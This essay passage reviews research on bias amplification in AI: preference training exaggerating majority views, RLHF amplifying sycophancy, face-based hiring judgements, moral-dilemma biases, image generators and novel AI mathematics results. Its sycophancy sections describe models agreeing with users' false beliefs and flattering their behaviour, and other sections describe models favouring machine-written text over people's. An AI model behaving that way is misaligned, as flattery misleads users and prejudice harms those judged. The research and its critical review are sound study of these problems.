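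The reward model gives the same scores for a 60/40 split whether 60 percent of people firmly want A and 40 percent firmly want B, or everyone finds the two nearly equal and leans slightly towards A. Exaggerating the split does little harm if everyone is nearly indifferent, but if people firmly disagree, it shuts out a large minority.

Even with β = 1, the model may not reproduce human preferences accurately. If it has already learned a 60/40 lean toward A from its training text and the raters share that lean, the lean is multiplied in twice, and the model picks A 69 percent of the time.

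All of these figures assume that the reward model has learned the raters' split perfectly, that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices, that the language model can take on any probabilities, and that training continues until it reaches the best solution. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and developers have limited computing power and may stop training early. The 98 percent is therefore the result that this kind of training moves toward, and only measurements can show how close a deployed model is to it.

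Slocum and colleagues' experiments at least point in the predicted direction. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal solution as training with one. When they asked the trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. On multiple-choice tests, DPO also made a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

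### Losing the other answer

A model that nearly always gives A might still give B to anyone who asks for it. The exaggeration would then affect only the model's default answers, and a user from the minority could correct it with a one-sentence request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026).

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side or the other. They applied supervised fine-tuning to all three models, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from preferences to Llama. They left questions about work, family and some other topics out of the training to see whether the effects would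 spread to those topics.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the training data. This happened even when a model had originally leaned the other way, and it carried over to answers in the models' own words. The training examples all favoured one side, so the main experiments don't show a small majority growing, but they do provide evidence about the side the examples didn't favour.

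Before training, the models could answer from either point of view on request. As training went on, they increasingly gave the favoured answer even when the prompt described the opposing value and told them to follow it. To find out whether the models were refusing or could no longer tell which answer expressed which value, Dierking and colleagues asked them to identify the answer that expressed a given value. In most cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed this test.

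The loss was reversible. After a little training on the identification task alone, the Llama models went from almost never following the opposing side to following it on more than 90 percent of questions, and they largely kept their default. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other. But the speed of the recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the minority view hard to reach but had not erased it.

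These runs were deliberately extreme, whereas commercial training combines many aims. Still, users can't rely on a prompt to undo the exaggeration if training has also made the model less responsive to such prompts.

### When flattery grows

Sycophancy is a special case in which A is "agree with the user" and B is "correct the user". Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when preference training makes it worse. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.)

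Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let a be the share of the model's answers that agree with it before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing answers, m₀ the average among the correcting answers, and Z the average among all of them. At the ideal solution, the share of agreeing answers changes by

a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Sycophancy on that prompt therefore rises if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀. When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, this depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average. When β is small, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few flattering answers with very high scores can raise sycophancy even if correcting answers score higher on average.

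Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost vanishes if the model was already confident of the truth, because a(1 − a) is then close to zero. But the model has to be extremely confident. If it agrees with the false belief only 1 percent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40, the ideal solution at β = 0.1 agrees 37 percent of the time.

To see how often the condition holds, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, taking more samples increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it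 on the others.

The reward models favoured the truth more often than not, so preference training should make a model less sycophantic on most such questions. The exact percentages may not hold in ordinary use, because the researchers told the model to agree or disagree, and it might have answered differently without that instruction. The sampling test is more convincing because it correctly predicted the direction of change.

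### Remedies and what they cost

Each remedy requires someone to decide which proportions are right. This can be easy in image recognition, where Wang and Russakovsky's adjusted cut-off requires only the true share of men in the photographs. Hall and colleagues suggest choosing a network's size, training time and other settings to limit amplification, but developers would need to know which group each example belongs to and might lose some accuracy. In one experiment, amplification was lowest when the penalty on large weights was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy.

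Slocum and colleagues propose a preference-training method called Soft Preference Learning. The usual penalty pulls the model towards its old answers and also rewards it for keeping its answers varied. Their method gives variety its own weight, α, and the resulting formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/α. If the model starts from equal probabilities and α = 1, a 60/40 split among raters becomes a 60/40 split in the answers.

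In practice, quality declines before α gets that high, and Slocum and colleagues found that an intermediate setting worked best. For their stories about doctors they used β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, which would still turn 60/40 into 88/12. Ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium mathematics problems. The more varied model did better only on the hardest ones, where it had up to 128 attempts and could benefit from trying different approaches. Copying the raters perfectly is not always desirable either. Raters in the preference data they used disagreed with each other 37 percent of the time, and much of that was probably random error.

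Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer directly set the proportions of different views in a model's answers. In their method, stance-distribution matching, one language model identifies prompts on which several views are reasonable, another rates the position of each answer, and training penalises the model if the overall mix differs from a target. In two small trials, this moved the mix closer to its target while the model still learned a separate preference. The trials could not determine who should choose the target, and that choice would be political on many of the questions where it matters most.

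Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep preference training from making a model more sycophantic, but they haven't trained a model with it. The penalty also depends on reliably detecting agreement with a false belief, and a model trained against that detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### Is bias built in?

A more pessimistic view is that adjustments like these can't reach the source of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) compares three statements: a nurse is a healthcare worker, a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. All three are statistically true in the United States, but only the first is part of what "nurse" means. It is also fine to guess from the colour of someone's work clothes that they are a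 nurse, but not to assume at a party that the woman in a dress is a nurse and the man in a suit isn't.

Resnik argues that a language model has no basis for telling these three apart, because it is trained only to predict text, and all three appear in text in the same way. He doesn't think preference training can fix this, because it replaces the biases of many writers with those of a few raters, and its penalty for straying from the original model preserves harmful associations along with useful ones.

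The claim that a model has no basis for the distinction seems too strong. People also write about which assumptions are insulting, and a model has to learn something about those judgements to predict that text well. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference but replies that its underlying associations may stay the same. He cites work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models that described African Americans flatteringly were still prejudiced against text in African American dialect. This is a serious reply, but it also means that a model's good answers can't count against his position, which he acknowledges he can't prove.

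His point about the penalty fits poorly with Slocum and colleagues' formula. If a model favours a stereotyped answer by 1,000 to 1 and 80 percent of raters prefer the alternative, the ideal solution at β = 0.1 favours the alternative by about 1,000 to 1. So the penalty's pull towards the original model is far too weak to protect a stereotype that raters have seen and disliked. The stereotype may well survive in situations that no rater has looked at, which would fit Hofmann's results.

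Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that biased text alone does not explain which biases appear in a model, or why some seem to be new. They propose that models treat all their training text as true, without monitoring whether the source is reliable or correcting for it when it isn't. This is useful because a claim that appears on a thousand websites may come from a single unreliable author. But checking sources would not have helped with the cooking photographs, whose labels may all have been correct.

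If Resnik's argument is right, a language model will have harmful biases. It doesn't follow that they must be larger than those in the data, and much of the exaggeration depends on cut-offs, temperatures and penalties that developers can change. Resnik limits his claim to general-purpose models that learn from a huge, mostly unselected sample of human text, with nothing else to ground what they learn, and he accepts that his conclusion could change if developers build them differently.

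## Do models exaggerate human bias, copy it or reduce it?

Researchers can measure whether the models people use exaggerate human bias by comparing the models' output with the world, with the data the models learned from, or with people's answers to the same questions. These three baselines often lead to different conclusions.

### One age gap, three baselines

Age suits this comparison because, unlike warmth or competence, it has a correct value. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses age to study how the internet and language models portray women and men. American census data since 2009 show no clear age difference between working women and working men, but women appear younger than men online. The researchers collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour",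 and hired 6,392 people to judge the sex and age of the faces. They also analysed pictures and videos from Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, nearly 1.4 million in all, and found the same pattern on every platform. For celebrities whose true ages they knew, the age gap between men and women was 6.5 years on IMDb, 5.4 in Google Images and 3.3 on Wikipedia.

These photographs can be accurate and still give a misleading impression of working women. IMDb, for example, could record every actress's age correctly, but it covers the people whom film studios chose to cast.

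In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations. They supplied 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, and requested 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation. In the resulting 34,560 résumés, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

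The human baseline comes from an experiment with 459 Americans. A control group searched Google for pictures of things like apples and guitars, then estimated the average age of people in various occupations and said which sex was more common in each. When participants thought an occupation was mostly female, their age estimates were 2.15 years lower, after allowing for differences between occupations and between participants.

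| Baseline | How much younger the women are | ChatGPT's gap of 1.6 years is |
|---|---|---|
| American workers in the census | no systematic difference | an exaggeration |
| Celebrities in online photographs | 3.3 to 6.5 years | an understatement |
| Estimates by American participants | 2.15 years | about the same |

Guilbeault and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT amplifies the bias holds relative to the census, but the model's gap is no larger than the one people imagine. The difference between 1.6 and 2.15 probably means little, because one figure concerns a single applicant and the other everyone in an occupation. The photographs are only a stand-in for the model's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Guilbeault and colleagues also found that nine older language models associate men with age, but that association isn't measured in years, so it can't be compared with the 1.6.

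The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher (a correlation of 0.27), and age raised men's scores more than women's. The highest scores went to older men, but among young applicants, women scored higher than men. No recruiters scored the same résumés, so the size of this bias can't be compared with human bias. Its direction is consistent with human bias, because participants in the control group also preferred older hires for occupations they thought of as male.

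### The case for amplification

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes AI systems as "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias". It says that studies typically find larger effects in models than in the training data or the people who produced it, that some biases appear in no training data, and that many are growing with each generation of models. If these claims are right, cleaner data would not solve the problem.

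They cite five studies for the claim about exaggeration, two of them by Lehr and Banaji. One of these, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026), reports the most striking figures. People quickly decide from a face whether someone is competent or trustworthy, although research finds that these judgements have little or no basis in reality. Lehr and colleagues used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered in steps to look more or less competent to human raters. They showed GPT-4o two versions of the same face and asked which person was more competent, or more incompetent. Across 600 trials, the model made the choice that human ratings predicted 87.8 percent of the time. The researchers put the figure for people at 62.7 percent.

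The second number is an estimate, because the human participants rated single faces on a nine-point scale instead of choosing between two. Lehr and colleagues converted the ratings into choices with a standard formula, Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. The formula gives a probability of choosing the higher-rated face, which rises with the gap between the two faces' average ratings and falls towards 50 percent as the ratings become more scattered. Some of that scatter may come from generous raters who give mostly sixes and strict ones who give mostly fours. This difference between raters would lower the estimate, but it wouldn't affect a choice between two faces side by side.

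The researchers also had GPT-4o rate some of the faces on the nine-point scale, to get closer to the human task. The altered features accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the model's ratings and less than 4 percent in people's. But this compares one model, asked 50 times about each face, with many people, and a single rater is normally more consistent than a group. Lehr and colleagues describe both comparisons as demonstrations, and leave open whether the model is more biased or just more uniform.

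Across a whole labour market, uniform bias can do as much harm as stronger prejudice. Suppose 63 of 100 recruiters prefer the first of two candidates' faces and 37 prefer the second. A model that always gives the more popular answer is no more biased than any one of the 63. But if an employer replaces all 100 recruiters with that model, the first candidate's chance of being preferred rises from 63 percent to 100 percent.

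Newer models did not do better. GPT-5 chose the expected face 94.3 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash Preview 95.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 89.0 percent, which does not differ significantly from GPT-4o's rate. The models were also asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. GPT-4o recommended the more competent-looking person 75.2 percent of the time and GPT-5 97.0 percent. When the two faces differed only slightly, GPT-4o chose the "competent" face no more often than chance, while GPT-5 still chose it in 91.1 percent of trials. The models were instructed to rely on their instincts when uncertain, so they may give such advice less readily in ordinary use.

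### Moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) directly compares the moral judgements of models and people by giving both the same problems. According to Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), the first of its four studies compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. The problems were 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine choices between self-interest and the good of a group.

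In the dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. Psychologists call this preference omission bias. People have it too, so here the models exaggerated a human bias. On the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people.

The models also tended to answer "no" however a question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. Rewording changed people's answers much less. Dolan's article discusses this yes–no bias alongside omission bias, but it is a poor example of amplification because people barely have it. Both biases persisted in the models when Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas for 474 new participants, and when they used everyday quarrels from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

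In the fourth study, the base version of Llama 3.1 showed neither bias, but the version its developer had tuned as a chatbot showed both. A third version, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither. This comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that these biases come from tuning the model to fit the developer's idea of a good chatbot, not from the human text used to train the base model.

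*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas. A model that answers "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" may be biased towards rejecting whatever the question proposes, towards the word "no", or towards the last option. Huang separated these biases by varying the question and the order of the options, and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

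With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that on average it endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points more often when doing so required saying "no". The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of the 0.91 and the position of the option for 0.21. Once Huang controlled for both, the model showed no significant preference for rejecting anything. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, scored only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary test, but with neutral labels it strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42).

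Huang did not retest the older models, but these results make it doubtful that a lean towards "no" reflects a moral outlook. The same lean appears in ordinary survey questions. Survey respondents are known to agree too readily. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this habit in models and instead found a preference for "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the labels A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to B by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

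Labels can even make a model appear to have a moral preference. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked four models which group of people or animals a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and concluded that models might be "more uncompromising" than people, an apparent case of amplification. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the software that wrote the dilemmas had distributed the options unevenly between the labels. In 6,278 of 8,317 dilemmas that set pets against humans, "Case 1" was the choice that favoured the pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer pets to people by about three to one.

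Llama 2, one of the models Takemoto tested, reversed nearly all its preferences when Oh and Demberg changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They then wrote a balanced set of dilemmas and tried 16 versions of the prompt. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 versions for only 12.6 percent of the dilemmas. It was most consistent in preferring humans to pets and more lives to fewer.

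Some of the agreement between larger models and people seems to be real. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models and found that commercial models, and open ones with more than 10 billion weights, came fairly close to human judgements. Huang also found that models have stable moral positions if researchers avoid the yes-or-no format. Models' ratings on a numerical scale barely changed when Huang reworded the question, and they agreed well with what the models wrote in their own words (a median correlation of 0.87). A claim that models exaggerate a moral bias is much more convincing if the result holds when the question format changes in this way.

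### Biases that appear only in indirect tests

Marin-Llobet and colleagues are most worried about biases that don't show up when someone asks a model about them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models up to GPT-4 the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. Several models were more likely to give the speaker of African American English a low-status job, convict them of a crime and sentence them to death. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that the stereotypes behind these decisions were worse than anything people now "willingly say".

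This comparison is uneven because it tested the models' stereotypes indirectly but relied on what people were willing to state about their own. Someone who would never voice a racial stereotype might still trust a witness less because of how the witness speaks. To show that models are more prejudiced than people, researchers would have to give people the same pairs of texts and ask for the same verdicts. The study is strong evidence of serious racial bias in the models, but it doesn't show that a human jury would be less biased.

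Bai and colleagues report a similar gap in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), which covered eight models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models passed tests that asked about prejudice openly, but made stereotyped associations when the test was indirect. Many people who reject prejudice when asked also make stereotyped associations on the Implicit Association Test. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that models have "mirrored" this human divide between stated and hidden attitudes. Bai's result is therefore at least as good evidence that models copy human bias as that they exaggerate it.

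A biased association does not always lead to a biased decision. Lehr and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated professions but did not rate male candidates higher for those jobs. They suspect that developers have trained models to avoid well-known biases about sex and race but have not considered biases about faces. That would explain why the same model can look fair in one hiring test and unfair in another.

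The dialect and association studies predate the models now in use. The results for faces suggest that newer models can still have hidden biases, but the dialect test still needs to be repeated on them.

### Engineers and hospital executives

Researchers can rarely compare a model's output with its training data, but they can with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a public collection of pictures and captions. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) generated pictures for 62 occupations from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, they compared how far the share of women was from 50 percent in the generated pictures and in training pictures whose captions named that occupation. On average, the generated pictures were 12.6 percentage points further from an even split. For example, women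 made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 percent of those in the generated pictures.

Much of this difference came from the captions. People tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics included the mechanic's sex, compared with only 30 percent for male mechanics. In a hypothetical collection of 20 female and 80 male mechanics, the captions would therefore omit the sex of about 6 women and 56 men, so women would make up only about 10 percent of this group. The prompt "a mechanic" also omits sex, so a model that had copied its data perfectly would draw women about 10 percent of the time. A researcher who compared this with the 20 percent in the whole collection would conclude that the model had exaggerated the stereotype.

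Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the training captions and the prompts more alike. When they used only training captions that didn't mention sex, the average exaggeration fell from 12.6 to 8.7 points. When they also picked the captions most similar to their prompts, it fell to 4.4. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.7. That figure is low partly because many captions specify the person's sex and the model nearly always follows them. For captions that don't specify sex, the exaggeration was 2.1 points.

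Some exaggeration may remain. When prompts asked for "A portrait photo of" someone in an occupation, the gap was still 8.7 points after the closest matching of captions. The researchers tested only two early versions of Stable Diffusion. Even so, their result undermines a common way of measuring amplification. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a study of image generators by Federico Bianchi and colleagues as evidence that models exaggerate their data. But Seshadri and colleagues point out that this study used real-world statistics and did not examine the training data.

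The explanation makes little difference to someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it matters to a developer, who might otherwise look for a fault in the training method when the solution is to rewrite the captions.

Image generators exaggerate some real-world disparities and understate others. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2025) asked three generators for 100 faces in each of four senior hospital jobs. They compared the share of men in the images with figures for up to 4,397 American hospitals.

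| Share of men | Real hospitals | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6.0 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 73.2% | 100% | 96% | 68% |
| Chief financial officers | 65.2% | 100% | 84% | 42% |
| Chief medical officers | 85.7% | 100% | 91% | 53% |
| Chief nursing officers | 9.4% | 46% | 7% | 38% |

Most chief executives are men, but Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E showed almost no women in the job, or none at all. The share of women among the chief executives drawn by Google's Imagen was close enough to the real share that the difference could be chance. But Imagen hardly copied reality, because its figures were closer to an even split than the real ones in all four jobs. It overrepresented women among medical officers and men among nursing officers. Google had earlier withdrawn the generator over historically inaccurate pictures. A deliberate push for balance would explain Imagen's results,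 although Gisselbaek and colleagues did not test this.

DALL-E's nursing officers are harder to explain. If it exaggerated stereotypes, it should have drawn almost no men, yet nearly half were male. Perhaps the word "chief" led it to draw more men and "nursing" led it to draw fewer. Applying Seshadri and colleagues' measure to the table, with real hospitals as the baseline, gives an average exaggeration of 9.8 points for DALL-E and 12.3 for Midjourney. DALL-E appears less biased only because, in the average, its surplus of male nursing officers cancels much of its surplus of male executives.

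Gisselbaek and colleagues conclude that the generators "reflect and amplify" bias in favour of white people and men. White faces made up 94.5 percent of DALL-E's pictures and 51.5 percent of Imagen's. But the researchers found no figures on the race of real hospital leaders, so they had no baseline for judging whether either generator amplified racial bias.

### How much of the case holds up

There is little evidence that language models exaggerate the bias in their training data. Most of the companies keep that data secret, so Lehr and Cheung could compare their models only with people, not with the data itself. Marin-Llobet and colleagues recognise this problem and ask developers to disclose their data sources and give researchers access to models from each stage of training. The evidence is somewhat stronger in image recognition, where Zhao and colleagues could compare a program with the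 photographs it was trained on.

Some claims hold up when models are compared with people. One concerns the preference for inaction. Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same dilemmas and found the same pattern in several sets. Another concerns flattery, since models approved of users' behaviour more often than human respondents did. In both cases, later training is a more likely cause than the original training text. The result for faces probably holds up too, but the size of the gap, 25 percentage points, is uncertain until people have been given the same choices as the models.

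Some biases grow with each generation of models, but others do not. GPT-5 relied on faces more than GPT-4o did. In Huang's tests, neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how biased its answers were, and Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases of every kind. In the comparison of 52 models, updates sometimes moved a model's moral choices closer to people's and sometimes further away.

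Models now make other human errors less often. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) write in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that more recent models show fewer of the reasoning biases psychologists have found in people. They cite a 2023 study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, in which ChatGPT avoided many of the quick, wrong answers that earlier models had given to trick questions. Here the models also fail to reproduce human reasoning accurately, though most users would welcome the difference.

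Dentella and colleagues warn against treating such models as neutral. In one of their examples, most people prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate, although the two are identical. Treating them the same seems plainly better. In their other example, which has no such clear answer, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve and hit one other person instead. Removing a model's preference for inaction would change what the car does, but whoever removed it would still have to decide whether killing one person to save three is right.

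## Can a model go beyond the human data it learned from?

Vallor told New Humanist that "all an AI mirror can reflect is the past," because it has no other data. She argues that people who let such a mirror plan their future will stay on the path they are already on. But her reason isn't enough to show that models can't produce anything new, since everything a person has learned also comes from the past. A better test is whether models ever produce something that nobody put in, such as a prejudice no one held or a solution no one knew.

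### Prejudice against invented groups

A decision-maker can acquire a prejudice without hearing it from anyone. Imagine a manager who hires from two groups, the Blues and the Greens, in each of which 70 percent of workers do the job well. The manager tries one worker from each group and afterwards always hires from the group with the better success rate. The probability that one of the first two workers succeeds and the other fails is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent. If the Blue worker succeeds and the Green worker fails, the Greens' success rate is zero. The Blues' rate may fall, but it can never reach zero because they have one success. So the manager never hires a Green again, and never finds out that the Greens are just as good. A manager who picked a group at random one time in ten would keep hiring some Greens, and their success rate would gradually approach 70 percent.

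In 2025 Wu and colleagues had language models choose among members of invented groups that were equally good. The models explored too little, so their early choices led to a lasting prejudice against some groups. The models couldn't have learned which groups to avoid from any text, because the groups didn't exist.

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports stereotypes in simulated workplaces where the workers were language models identified by numbers instead of names. At first the models barely associated any worker with a particular job, but stereotypes emerged as they interacted. When the researchers instead described each worker's age, sex and appearance, more familiar prejudices appeared without any interaction. The highest association score, 0.52, was between a 28-year-old man with glasses and the job of data scientist, although his description mentioned no qualifications.

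A group can also develop a bias that its members don't show on their own. The models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) appeared unbiased in their first interaction, but came to favour particular conventions as each built up a memory of earlier rounds. This also happened in models without fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the only cause.

These prejudices could still come partly from human data. Which group loses out depends on chance, but people also tend to judge a group by its first few members, and a model could have learned that habit from text. A model that has learned to continue patterns may also treat a short run of results as a pattern to continue.

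The same doubt applies to favouritism. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people favour their own group even when they were assigned to it arbitrarily, and models' training data presumably includes descriptions of those experiments. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups handed out points over ten rounds. When an agent had to split ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider, the group names produced a median favouritism of about 6 points in the twelve models that showed any. This fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. The history of earlier rounds had a stronger effect, of roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 models, even when giving points away meant keeping fewer.

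A model may well learn the habit of prejudice from people, but not the particular prejudice. Removing every insult to every real group from the training text would not prevent a model from becoming prejudiced against a new group.

### A taste for machine-written text

Another bias without an obvious human source is a preference for text written by models. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between human-written texts about products and academic papers and versions by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the machine-written versions. The researchers warn that similar models could discriminate against humans in general if they make economic decisions.

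GPT-4 may simply write better product descriptions, so Laurito and colleagues also recorded how often people preferred the machine-written version. They use this human preference as the baseline and count only a stronger preference as bias.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the results to test whether models recognise and favour their own style. It compared scores across pairings of the model that wrote the texts and the model that chose between them. Scores were not detectably higher when the writer and chooser were the same model.

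A shared taste suggests a shared cause, which could be human data. Raters tend to reward smooth, well-organised answers, so preference training might teach many models both to write in that style and to choose it. Pretraining could also contribute, because a model gives typical text a high probability and tends to write it. Either way, the origin claim would be true of this bias because people helped to cause it, but the fidelity claim would be false because few people share it.

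### Solutions that no person had

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a proof checker can confirm an answer that nobody had thought of. One recent case concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Its formulas consist of many clauses, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", and the task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments.

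In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, it states that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Each added variable would then multiply the work by at least a fixed factor. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too.

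In October 2026 internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted it. Their algorithms need roughly

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) sinks towards zero as n grows, so whatever c one picks, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of its version on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

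Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how the algorithm works. It turns the formula into a network in which a string of bits connects every pair of nodes. The number of satisfying assignments is a sum over all possible strings, with the condition that both ends of each connection have the same string. The algorithm rewrites the tests of this condition as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which it can calculate efficiently in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the merged network. The reduction in computation builds up extremely slowly. By Majdoddin's estimate, even an improved version would overtake the best existing methods for general 3-SAT only when the number of variables has about 2.6 billion digits.

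"No human input" describes the search for the algorithm. The model had learned its mathematics from people, and Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, including some on tensor networks, the kind of network the algorithm works on, and others on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that mathematicians discovered in the nineteenth century. People had also posed the question and worked out why it mattered, but the algorithm itself was new. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler, 18-page refutation. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore approaches.

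OpenAI's October release also included a way to multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps that grows more slowly than n log n. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, recalls that experts widely believed n log n to be the limit. Harvey, who helped discover the previous fastest method, considers the new bound plausible and calls it "utterly ridiculous". It is hard to see results like this as copies of common patterns, because repeating what mathematicians usually write would have meant claiming that no such method exists.

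Within hours of each other in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checked AI proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, as Quanta Magazine reports in *Transformation*. The conjecture, which specialists call VP ≠ VNP, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the table has a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. In a 30 × 30 table, each is a sum of more than 10³² products. There is a well-known shortcut for calculating the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. Experts expected him to be right, and he had supplied the definitions, but the models found the proof that people had been missing for 47 years.

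Models still fail at most problems of this kind. OpenAI's October release solved 372 open problems, under 10 percent of those the company had given its model, according to Fortnow (2026) in *Open No More*. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that settling the more famous question of whether P equals NP needs "new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own", though he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

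The models may have only recombined known techniques, but if that counts as mirroring, so does the work of most mathematicians. In May 2026, the computer scientist William Gasarch noted that an earlier AI result needed only known mathematics, and gave this as one reason to expect few such results. By September he had dropped the argument. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), he writes that he suspects 99 percent of all theorems use mathematics that is already known.

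This also changes what Vallor's goat puzzle can show. She told New Humanist that models mirror common patterns "even when they get the answer right". On that view, a model that simply rowed the goat across would also be mirroring, so no result on the puzzle could count against her view. The failure is better evidence of unreliability than of mirroring. A model may confuse an easy question with a famous hard one and still find an algorithm that no person had found.

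### Does training on checked results add abilities?

A model can go beyond the human data it learned from if it is trained on results that can be checked, because the reward depends on passing a test rather than on resembling human text. If one in a thousand attempts at writing a sorting program passes the test with a method no programmer would use, training makes that method more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only brings out those the model already had.

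On the second view, training mostly sharpens the model's existing preferences, much as a low temperature does. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared the two views in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* by using the same training procedure with different rewards. They rewarded one version of a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, and another for answers to which the original model assigned high probability, whether or not they were correct.

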